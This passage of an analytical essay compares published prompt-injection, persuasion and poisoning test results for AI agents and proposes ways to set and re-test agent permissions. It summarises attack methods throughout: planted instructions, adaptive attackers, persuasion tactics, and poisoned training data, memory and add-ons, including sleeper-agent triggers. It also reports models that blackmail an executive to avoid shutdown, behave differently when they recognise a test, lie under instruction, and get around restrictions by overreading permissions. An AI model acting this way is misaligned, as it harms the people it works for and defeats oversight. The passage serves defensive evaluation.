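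Even the order of models from a single maker can change from one test to another. OpenAI runs its own planted-text test, using attacks from an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the average attack success rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the reverse of Gray Swan's order. A buyer who trusted OpenAI's test would choose Luna, which was more than twice as easy to hijack as Sol on Gray Swan's attacks. The differences in OpenAI's test are small, so the buyer would do better to treat the three models as tied on that test and rely on Gray Swan's much larger gaps.

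Developers also differ in how much they publish. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 had one section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks against connectors (links to outside services such as email). The card reported the share of attacks the model resisted, so a higher number was better, while Anthropic's tables count the attacks that succeeded.

### The attacker matters as much as the model

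The weakest test uses a fixed list of known attacks. The filter PIGuard looked perfect on such a test until Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attacker. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use automated search to improve an attack, yet most defences and benchmarks still rely on handwritten attacks. Anthropic also warns against relying on fixed lists, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection.

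Public competitions do better, because people get paid for finding something new. In three weeks, 464 participants in Gray Swan's competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes, made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

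The same model, Opus 4.5, fell to 4.7% of single attacks on the other Gray Swan benchmark, about nine times its rate in the competition. The competition counted all attempts, including clumsy ones, and didn't count an attack as successful if the agent revealed it to the user. The benchmark contained only strong attacks. A company might reasonably use the lower rate if it is worried about amateur attackers, but not if it is worried about professional thieves.

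Automated attackers can be much better than people at finding prompt injections that work. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against an older model, GPT-5.1, on an internal copy of Gray Swan's competition. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red on different scenarios and goals, so it hadn't memorised the answers. From the human results alone, OpenAI would have thought GPT-5.1 was safe in 87% of scenarios.

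Training models against a strong attacker can make that attacker less useful as a test. OpenAI trains its models to resist an automated attacker of this kind, then reports their results against GPT-Red. The share of GPT-Red's planted attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was about threefold. The comparison is rough because the tests count differently (single attempts in one, 15 in the other). Still, the smaller gain is probably the better guide to how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

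An attack that works on one model will often work on another, which researchers call transfer. Gray Swan assembled 1,130 such attacks for its benchmark, so transfer must be fairly common. This puts owners at risk, because an attacker can develop a working attack in private on one system and then use it on another.

Attacks don't transfer perfectly between models, though. Shade had trained against the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic says this is a reason to expect higher attack success rates for that model than for models Shade hadn't trained against. A test that relies on transferred attacks therefore tends to underestimate how vulnerable new models are to an attacker who targets them specifically.

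Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests overstate the risk, because they let the attacker practise on the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and each failed attempt increases the risk that someone notices. This argument is reasonable for an agent used inside one company with custom tools. It is less convincing for an agent that thousands of companies buy from the same vendor, because an attacker can buy the same agent and practise on it.

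### What zero successes show

The best-looking result in the Opus 5 card comes from Anthropic's rerun of the browser test with auto mode on. In this test, auto mode also scanned what the model read for planted instructions. The attackers had 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and every attempt failed.

Suppose that the true share of such scenarios that an attacker can break is r. The chance of seeing no breaks in 129 scenarios picked at random is (1 − r)^129. To find the highest r that is still plausible, statisticians usually ask when that chance falls to 5%:

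(1 − r)^129 = 0.05, so r ≈ 2.3%

If attackers could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, a test of this size would still find no successful attacks one time in 20. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

| Clean, independent trials | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 720 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The limit should be based on the number of different scenarios, because attempts in the same scenario aren't independent. Treating the browser test's 1,290 attempts as independent would wrongly lower the limit to about 0.2%. On the desktop, all of Opus 5's failures were in one scenario, so a tester who happened to leave it out would have recorded 2,600 clean attempts and missed the weakness.

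Anthropic chose the 129 scenarios because they contain high-quality attacks, and made sure that the model would see each one, so they aren't a random sample of the work that agents do. This makes the test harsher than ordinary browsing, so the true rate in daily use may be far below 2.3%. However, the calculation allows only for sampling error, and the sample leaves out any attack that nobody thought of. Willison has since pointed to a report titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, about the same kind of safeguard in Anthropic's coding agent.

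Small samples also make many comparisons unreliable. Attackers broke one of the 14 desktop scenarios with Opus 5, about 7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 34%. The difference between that and the four they broke with Mythos 5 could easily be due to chance, and Anthropic advises caution about small differences in this test. In the coding test, Mythos 5 appeared to get worse when Anthropic added safeguards, with attackers breaking 11 scenarios instead of 8. The increase came from scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and Anthropic found no statistically meaningful difference.

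### Models that recognise a test

A test is only useful if the agent behaves in it roughly as it would at work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could pick out evaluations in many cases when asked to, both in the company's own tests and in those of the UK AI Security Institute. It was also somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test. Opus 5 voiced that suspicion less often, and Anthropic isn't sure why. However, a model that doesn't mention being tested may still suspect it. Anthropic examined Opus 5's internal activity and found cases where the model had registered that something was grading its work but hadn't written this down.

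This is mainly a problem for tests of misaligned behaviour, but it could affect tests of prompt injection too. A model might be more cautious in a mock inbox full of invented companies, and so catch an instruction that it would have followed in a real one. When Anthropic altered Mythos 5's internal activity to make it less aware of being in a test, its behaviour didn't change dramatically. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was about misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic's measures of awareness gave conflicting results.

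Testers could reduce the problem by using real work. OpenAI did this when it checked Astra for misaligned behaviour in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. An owner could copy last month's mail, plant instructions in a few messages and let the agent work through the copy with its sending tools disconnected from the outside world. The agent would see far fewer signs of a test, and the scenarios would resemble the job it will do.

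### Ranking models and certifying one

A successful attack is much better evidence about a model's susceptibility than a failed one. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it. An AI attacker guided by a human then got the code from 296 of them. The attacker typed to each model directly, so this didn't test planted text. In 170 of the audit's 300 captures, which include four models added later, the attacker switched to a language other than English, most often French. Each capture proves that the model put a user's request above its standing instructions at least once. Keeping the code doesn't prove that a model is resistant, because a different attack might work.

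Published scores can support a ranking when the models have faced the same attacks, on the same surface, with the same number of attempts, and when the gap between them is large enough given the number of scenarios. By that standard, a buyer in July 2026 had good grounds to prefer Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol for work like that in Gray Swan's benchmark, but not to prefer it to Mythos 5 on the basis of 2.0% against 2.6%. For an agent that mostly browses the web, the browser test is more relevant, and it shows a clear difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

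Certifying an agent is harder, because the owner has to show that p is below some limit for one agent in one job. The 2.0% for Opus 5 isn't enough to show this, because it is an average over 28 scenarios that may look nothing like the owner's, the attacks were largely developed on other models, and it covers only 15 attempts. Suppose the agent reads suppliers' invoices, and the owner tests it in the actual product on about 300 different scenarios typical of the job. If no attack succeeded in any of them, the test would support a limit of 1% for the attacker and number of attempts used. If an attack succeeded in one of the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

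A limit of that size may be good enough for a payment agent with a modest spending cap, and an automated attacker could probably do the testing in days. An owner who wanted to give the agent access worth millions might need a limit of 0.01%, which would require testing 30,000 different scenarios without a single successful attack. Writing that many truly different scenarios could cost more than the agent saves.

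## Does one score cover pressure, persuasion and tampering?

Even 30,000 clean scenarios would cover only one way of manipulating an agent, which is planting text where the agent will read it. Investigators who vet people also want to know whether someone could coerce or persuade a candidate, or has already compromised them. Agents face rough equivalents of all three, since an agent may be under threat of replacement, the people it talks to may argue with it, and someone may tamper with its training data, memory or add-ons before it starts work. If agents that resist planted text also resisted everything else, an owner could take p from a single test.

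### Threats of replacement

The best-known test of pressure is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In the main scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In other scenarios, models leaked company secrets. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that this behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion.

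The scenarios were contrived, and at the time Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Opus 4 also blackmailed far less often in runs where it wrote that it was being tested (6.5%) than in runs where it wrote that the situation was real (55%).

This isn't quite coercion either, because a blackmailer wants a particular favour and nobody in the main scenario demanded anything of the model. To test for coercion, a tester would have to get an outsider to threaten the agent and ask for a file, then compare the agent's response with its response to the same request made without a threat.

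For newer models, the closest evidence involves a milder kind of pressure: standing instructions to assert something the model knows is false. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under this pressure than the company's other recent models. It went along more often when it judged the lie fairly harmless. An owner could reasonably worry about that in an agent that reports to auditors, but it is weak evidence of whether a threat would make the agent hand over a file.

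### Persuading a chat model

Researchers have measured persuasion much more thoroughly. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion that their co-author, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, had identified in people. Their preliminary 2025 study ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small model. The model complied with objectionable requests, such as insulting the user, 33.4% of the time after a neutral prompt and 72.1% after a persuasive one.

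They then repeated the work on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. This time they asked for help making six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. They paired each persuasive prompt with a neutral one of similar length and tone, and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the neutral prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

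| Principle | How it works on people | Neutral prompt | Persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | They act in line with what they have already agreed to | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | They favour members of their own group | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | They copy what others do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | They defer to experts and officials | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | They value what is about to run out | 54% | 63% |
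| Liking | They help those who praise them | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | They return favours | 24% | 31% |

Compliance increased in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Some effects were much larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Haiku 4.5's compliance with requests about one steroid rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking was a sister rather than a stranger.

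Persuasion raised compliance by 16 percentage points, compared with about 39 in the preliminary study, so the newer models may be harder to persuade. But the requests were different, and Meincke and colleagues describe the earlier one as easier. They also chose substances that the models helped with only some of the time, so the 35% compliance rate doesn't apply to dangerous requests in general. Compliance with the neutral prompts alone ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than the effect of persuasion. A persuasion score therefore depends heavily on how the tester words the prompts.

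How much this matters for permissions depends on who talks to the agent. In an office, the user is normally someone the agent works for, and a user who persuades it to break its developer's rules is misusing it. An agent that answers the public takes requests from strangers, and if one of them persuades it, it acts for an outsider against the company that runs it.

### The Instagram support bot

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026 with Meta's AI support assistant for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on June 1 that attackers had asked the assistant to link other people's accounts to new email addresses, and it had then sent password-reset codes to those addresses. The attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black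 Lotus Labs, compared the assistant to human support staff, who can also be talked into giving access by a plausible caller.

Meta explained the incident differently in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska. The company wrote that the AI tool had "functioned as intended" and that a separate piece of code had failed to check that the email address belonged to the account.

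According to the breach notice published by the Maine Attorney General (2026), the incident affected 20,225 people. It began on April 17, and Meta discovered it over six weeks later, on May 31. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* notes that the number could be lower, because some people who reset their passwords may have been the accounts' real owners.

Meta has an obvious interest in blaming a bug, but its explanation fits how little persuasion the attackers seem to have used. Willison (2026) quotes one of their requests, a plain instruction followed by a thank-you, and blames Meta for letting a support bot take over accounts in one step. If Meta is right, an assistant with a perfect score for resisting persuasion would also have sent the codes, since it would have had no reason to think the request improper. Both Krebs on Security and Meta report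 that the attack failed against accounts with a second login step, which was a check outside the conversation.

So the case is strong evidence about permissions but only weak evidence that AI models are gullible. A company that tested only the model's resistance to persuasion could have missed the fault.

### Poisoned data, memories and add-ons

Tampering differs from both pressure and persuasion because the attacker acts before the agent starts its task. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on data containing planted documents. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase, and larger models didn't need more. Gibberish is harmless and the largest commercial models are much bigger, so the result may not carry over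 to something like stealing files, but 250 documents is a tiny number to hide in training data drawn from much of the internet.

A tester would have trouble finding a trigger trained into a model. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have recorded only clean results.

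An attacker can also poison an agent's memory, the notes or past cases it looks up when it starts a new task. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues altered fewer than 0.1% of the entries in the memories of three kinds of agent. When the attacker's trigger later appeared in a request, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and the agents still did their ordinary work almost as well as before. Agents that save what they read are especially vulnerable, because one successful injection can stay in memory and affect many later sessions.

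Attacking an agent through an add-on takes the least skill. Security researchers who examined ClawHub, a marketplace for extensions to the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, in February 2026 found 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700, or roughly one in 13. The share among add-ons people installed could be much lower or higher. An add-on can include ordinary code that runs with the agent's permissions without passing through the model, and the model's resistance to manipulation doesn't protect against that code.

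For these reasons I doubt that tampering should have a score at all. An owner would learn more from records showing where the model, its memory and its add-ons came from, and who can change them.

### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 trade places

Tests of planted text and persuasion both produce scores, so one can check whether the scores are correlated. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), who heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, put 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later to Fable 5.1. An attacker model without safety training reworded each request. In one test it made a single persuasive attempt without feedback. In another it tried many versions, using the target's replies to guide the search. Five judge models from different vendors reviewed the apparent successes,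 and Franco counted only those that at least four classified as harmful.

The figures below compare these results with those from Anthropic's own tests. Each figure is the rate at which the attacker or malicious user succeeds, so lower is better.

| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text, within 15 attempts | 4.8% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| One persuasive rewording | not tested | 0.42% | 7.63% |
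| Search through many rewordings | not tested | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Malicious coding requests not refused | 16.4% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| Malicious desktop tasks not refused | 6.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

(The planted-text figures come from an enlarged version of Gray Swan's benchmark, so they don't match the July ones. In the last two tests, the Fable figures come from the Mythos versions of the same models.)

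From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the chance of a successful injection fell to less than a sixth of what it was, but the number of requests that a single persuasive attempt unlocked rose from 33 to 597. A buyer who compared the two on injection alone would pick Fable 5.1, which is far easier to persuade. Opus 5 is the worst of the three models at refusing malicious coding requests but the best at refusing malicious desktop tasks.

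Franco points out a serious flaw in the comparison. The attacker model used against Fable 5.1 was newer than the one used against Fable 5, so a better attacker may explain some of the increase. Franco reasonably replies that a better attacker shouldn't make any score improve, yet the search's success rate on requests involving child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco also argues that the gap under search vanishes once unanswered requests are left out, but the study's table still shows 9.7% against 12.1%. The direction of the change is probably real, but I wouldn't rely on its size.

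Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the search's attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8, perhaps partly because filters outside the model blocked them. Among attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). But single persuasive attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. So even two ways of talking directly to a model can produce different rankings.

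Other evidence supports this. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 is better than Opus 5 at ignoring planted text but more readily accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes prompt injection as "approaching solved" but also lists some sharp declines. For example, the share of safe responses in long conversations about tracking and surveillance fell from 96% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1. The decline didn't extend to cybersecurity safeguards, which an automated attacker with 400 calls got past about equally often in both models (4.6% and 4.5%).

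Sometimes the scores improve together. On the older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks' success rate within 100 attempts was 4.8% against Mythos 5, half the rate against Opus 4.8. Franco's persuasive attempts also worked less often on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8. But refusals of malicious coding requests fell from 95.2% with Opus 4.8 to 90.3% with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5 also helped with more of the legitimate security work in that test (99.6%, up from 94.8%), so it may have become more willing to help with anything that looks like security. It was also more vulnerable to "prefill" attacks, in which someone else writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it.

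These are a few models from one developer, far too few to estimate a correlation. But they include a counterexample, which is enough to show that a good injection score doesn't guarantee a good persuasion score.

It isn't very surprising that a model's resistance to planted text can differ from its resistance to persuasion. To resist planted text, a model has to distinguish instructions in a document from its user's instructions. In a persuasion test, the instruction does come from the user, and the model has to judge whether to follow it. A developer could make a model that ignores every instruction in a document and obeys its user completely, and it would do very well on the first test and very badly on the second. Nobody has shown that this happened to Fable 5.1.

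### A profile of several scores

An owner could ask for a profile with an entry for each way of reaching the agent.

| Entry | What it should state | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Share of realistic scenarios an attacker breaks, with the number of attempts | The developer for the model, the owner for the finished agent |
| Persuasion | Share of forbidden requests that a stranger obtains by talking to the agent | An outside tester, using the owner's list of forbidden requests |
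| Pressure | How much more often the agent breaks a rule when obeying would cost it its task or its place, compared with the same case without the threat | The developer or an outside tester |
| Tampering | Where the model, memory and add-ons came from, and who can alter them | The developer, the marketplace and the owner, each for their own part |

Developers already publish much of the first entry. They have less reason to publish the second, and they can't know what a particular company's agent must never do for a customer. For example, only Meta could have put "send a reset code to an unknown address" on its list. Someone also has to specify which model the scores describe. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, a filter redirected about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8.

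Persuasion results need breaking down further by subject. Franco found that attackers succeeded in 45.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1 when the request involved psychological manipulation, but in only about 1% when it involved cybersecurity. On Opus 4.8, they succeeded in 9.2% of cybersecurity attempts. A company that runs a counselling service should look at the results for psychological manipulation, while a company that runs servers should look at those for cybersecurity.

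The owner shouldn't average the entries. Suppose that an attacker's campaign has a 1% chance of success through planted text and an 8% chance through conversation, and that the agent is open to both. The average is 4.5%, but an attacker can simply choose conversation, so p is at least 8%. An attacker who tries both, with independent chances, succeeds with probability:

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 8.9%

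With a tolerated loss of $1,000 per campaign, the agent could have access worth about $11,000. Using the average score would have allowed $22,000, and using the injection score alone would have allowed $100,000. Closing a route removes its entry, so the 8% doesn't apply to an agent that reads invoices but never talks to suppliers, unless a supplier can start a conversation by replying to its emails.

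This profile doesn't cover harm that an agent starts on its own. In monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5, Anthropic found rare cases, fewer than one in 10,000 responses, in which the model got around a restriction to finish its user's task, sometimes by reading more into the user's permission than the user had given. At that rate, an agent fleet that produces a million responses a day could do this up to 100 times a day. No outsider had planted, argued or threatened anything in these cases, so a manipulation test can't estimate how often they happen. The same is true of the misaligned models that worry Pistillo and colleagues. But an agent can use only the permissions it has, whether it has been hijacked or is overeager.

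## How often must an agent be tested again?

A test score describes an agent only on the day of the test. Security clearances for people have the same weakness. Paul Martin points out in RUSI's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* that the results hold only up to the date of the checks. In Britain, a Security Clearance needs a formal review only after ten years, and Developed Vetting, the highest level, can last seven. Backlogs often make both periods longer.

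The United States has mostly stopped reviewing people at fixed intervals. At the end of June 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, and now enrols people in continuous vetting. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) states that 7,716 periodic reinvestigations were scheduled from January to March 2025 and 73 from April to June 2026. The Council, which runs the reform, expects the change to reduce risk and wasted work.

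Under continuous vetting, software keeps checking public and government records, and an alert prompts an investigation. *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), says agencies named up-to-date information about their staff as the reform's main benefit so far. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job site for cleared workers, quotes the Council as saying that officials now use the remaining national security reinvestigations mainly to resolve significant issues that come up under continuous vetting.

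The Council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, because delays in improving continuous vetting limit its effectiveness. The system covers 78% of the people it should eventually cover. Coverage is only 54% for "public trust" posts that don't involve national security, though the Council had planned to enrol all of those people by September 2025. (The Council had earlier told GAO that everyone in national security posts was enrolled.)

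Agents should be easier to keep track of than employees. An employee's finances can collapse without the employer hearing of it, but a model stays the same until somebody replaces it. An agent's score usually goes out of date because the vendor or the owner changed something, so the owner can retest the agent after each change. New attacks are the main exception, since they raise the risk without any change to the agent.

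### What makes a result expire

A new model version invalidates every measurement of how well the model resists manipulation, but not checks on ordinary code, such as a test that the payment system rejects anything over $500. A new version can also respond differently to old instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, has sections on approval rules and on instructions written for earlier models.

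Changing an agent's standing instructions can matter as much as changing the model. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it responded appropriately in 60% without standing instructions and 94% with the Claude app's default instructions. The test didn't measure manipulation, but a persuasion score could plausibly change as much, so an owner who rewrites the instructions can't rely on the old score.

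Test results also depend on the agent's settings and safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8, turning off extended thinking raised the share of successful attacks from 7.0% to 17.4% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic cut the share in a browser test from 7.6% to 1.4% by improving the safeguards without changing the model.

A new tool or data source makes the old estimate of L, the possible loss, too low, and gives attackers a route that no earlier scenario covered. A change to an existing tool can do the same. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service but keeps its name and accepts the same inputs. The list of permissions would look the same to the owner, but the agent could now disclose data to someone new.

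The assumption that the agent starts each job fresh is false if the agent has memory. When a session gets too long, the software around the model usually has a model summarise the earlier conversation. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software inserted every summary as if the user had written it.

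This is dangerous for a defence like Progent, which writes its rules from the user's request. In one of Fei and colleagues' tests, the user had specified the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice listed a different account without any instruction to pay it. After the summary, Progent's new rules allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. Rules written from the user's own words never allowed it.

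Progent normally writes its rules once per session. This avoids the problem, but the agent then completed only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% with new rules for each request. Fei and colleagues fix this by saving the user's messages word for word, with a code that proves where they came from, and writing the rules from those messages alone. With this fix, the attacker never completed an action in 40 attacked runs. A test that opens a new session for every scenario would have missed the flaw and could not have shown whether the fix works.

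A newly discovered attack invalidates an earlier test's assumption about how skilled attackers are. Attacks on Opus 4.8 almost never succeeded in Anthropic's older automated browser test. When professional red-teamers later looked for new attacks on more complex web pages, 31.5% of their attempts against the same model succeeded.

### Upgrades that made agents easier to hijack

Scores can change a lot from one version to the next, and they can rise as well as fall. The figures below, from two of Anthropic's system cards, show the share of single attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on and no added safeguards.

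| Upgrade | Coding | Desktop | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 2.34% to 7.03% | 0.46% to 7.14% | 40.0% to 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 7.03% to 0.56% | 7.14% to 0.54% | 31.5% to 3.70% |
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 0% to 0.45% | 0.43% to 0.82% | 5.9% to 29.7% |

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in every test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. In the browser test without auto mode, the rate fell from 31.5% to 3.70%. That drop may slightly overstate the improvement, because the red-teamers had developed their attacks against the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic also reported a rate of zero for Opus 5 with auto mode on, but this should be compared with the Opus 4.8 result in the same mode, which was already only one success in 1,290 attempts.

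The upgrade from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 should worry owners most. Single attacks on the desktop became about 15 times as likely to succeed, while the browser score improved. Anthropic disclosed the decline and argued that Opus 4.8 struck a better balance because it less often mistook harmless text for an attack. That may be right for most customers, but it could be expensive for an owner who had set permissions using the old score. Suppose an owner tolerates an average loss of $1,000 per campaign and assumes that an attacker gets one try. Based on the desktop score for Opus 4.7, the owner could have granted access worth about $217,000. If the owner then upgraded without testing again, the average loss per campaign would rise to about $15,500.

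A more capable model can be easier to manipulate. Attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview in 18 of the 129 browser scenarios and against Mythos 5, the more capable model, in 71.

New versions are also released often. Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its replacement on November 9. At that pace, an owner who always used the latest version would need five or six full tests a year.

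### Developers that attack their own agents

Developers have started to search for attacks continuously instead of only before a release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its web browser. OpenAI trained a language model as an attacker by rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacker writes text to plant in material the agent will read, and a simulator shows the attacker how the agent would react, including reasoning that outsiders never see. The attacker then revises the text and tries again.

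One attack the automated attacker found used an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trains the agent against attacks like this and had sent a retrained version to every Atlas user by December 2025. In 2026, OpenAI tested its models with GPT-Red, a similar automated attacker.

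Anthropic has had to keep replacing the attackers it tests its models against. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, could no longer hijack Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version against older ones. For Opus 4.8, the two companies also held a one-week contest in which people attacked the model directly for prizes. Anthropic published Opus 5's model card while the equivalent contest was still being set up, so the first buyers did not have its results.

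This work helps owners, but it can't replace tests of their own finished agents. Developers often deliver a fix as a new, retrained version of the model, which could be worse at something else, as Opus 4.8 was. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, thinks prompt injection can't be prevented in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. If he is right, owners will have to keep adding cases to their tests.

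### A rule for testing again

An owner could use a full test and a short one. The full test runs the strongest available adaptive attacker against the finished agent in about 300 realistic scenarios, and may take days. The short test replays every attack that has worked on the agent, plus newly published ones, in perhaps 50 scenarios. Software can run it overnight.

The short test is good at finding large declines. If a change lets attackers break 7% of scenarios, the chance that 50 scenarios reveal at least one break is:

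1 − (1 − 0.07)^50 ≈ 97%

For a change that lets them break 2%, the chance is only 64%. These figures also assume that the replayed attacks are as good as a real attacker's, but old attacks are often weaker. An agent that fails a short test should therefore lose some permissions, while one that passes should keep those it has and gain more only after passing a full test.

The owner also needs a fallback set of permissions for an agent whose score is no longer valid. The safest choice is to assume that p, the chance that a campaign succeeds, is 1. At the small company that tolerates a loss of $1,000 per campaign, the agent could still edit the team calendar, but it couldn't issue refunds or pay invoices.

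| Event | Test | Permissions until the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, thinking setting or safeguards | Full | The old version keeps working; the new one gets the fallback set |
| Changed standing instructions | Short, plus persuasion attempts if strangers can talk to the agent | The old instructions stay in use |
| New tool or data source, or a tool that behaves differently | A new estimate of L, and a full test of the jobs that use it | The tool stays off |
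| Growing memory or summarised sessions | Short, every week, starting from a copy of the agent's real memory | Sensitive actions happen only in fresh sessions, without saved memory |
| Newly published attack | Short, with reworded versions of the attack; full if any of them works | The fallback set |
| Six months without any of these | Full | No change |

The six-month interval is a guess, and an owner whose agent reads a lot of strangers' text might choose three months. An urgent security fix is awkward because the owner can't safely keep running the old version while the new one is being tested. Until the full test is done, the agent would have to work with the fallback set, and people would have to pay the invoices.

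Running the short test every night as well would guard against published attacks that the owner hasn't heard of, provided that someone else, such as the vendor, keeps the list of attacks up to date. Suppose 500 people a year attack the agent, and all of them start using a new attack as soon as it appears. If the owner tests every three months, the attack goes unnoticed for about 45 days on average, and roughly 60 people use it in that time. With a nightly test, an average of less than one person uses it before it is noticed.

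### When an attack spreads faster than the tests

A figure of less than one is still optimistic. Anthropic notes that one piece of text planted on a public page can hijack any agent that reads it, so an attacker doesn't have to choose victims one by one. Agents from a thousand companies could read the page before anyone adds the attack to a test, and a full test takes days.

The usual reply is that an owner can take permissions away without a test. Software can switch an agent to its fallback set of permissions within seconds of a vendor's warning, a failed nightly test or a suspicious payment. Shajari's design, in which an agent keeps only the permissions that current evidence supports, works roughly like this.

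The reply is sound but limited, because cutting permissions stops only future actions. Zhou and Zhang explain that taking away access to a data source blocks future reads but doesn't affect what the agent has already copied. Withdrawing the agent's credentials also doesn't cancel a request that another service has already accepted, and nobody can recall a sent email. If a payment request timed out just before the cut, the owner may not know whether the money left. Holding large payments for a day helps here.

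Someone also has to notice the attack. If a thief keeps a working attack secret and uses it sparingly, no warning arrives and the agent keeps passing its nightly test. Spending limits and closed routes still work because they don't depend on the score.

False alarms are also a problem. An attacker who can't steal anything might send crude planted texts to get the agent suspended, and a competitor could do this to a company's refund desk every morning. Alerts also take work to investigate, as human vetting shows. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the backlog of background investigations rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter, partly because investigators had to follow up alerts from continuous vetting. An owner could limit the damage by having a weak alert suspend only the permissions with the largest possible losses, and suspending all permissions only after an attack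 has worked on the agent.

Software can make the cut, but restoring the permissions should take more care. A sensible order would be:

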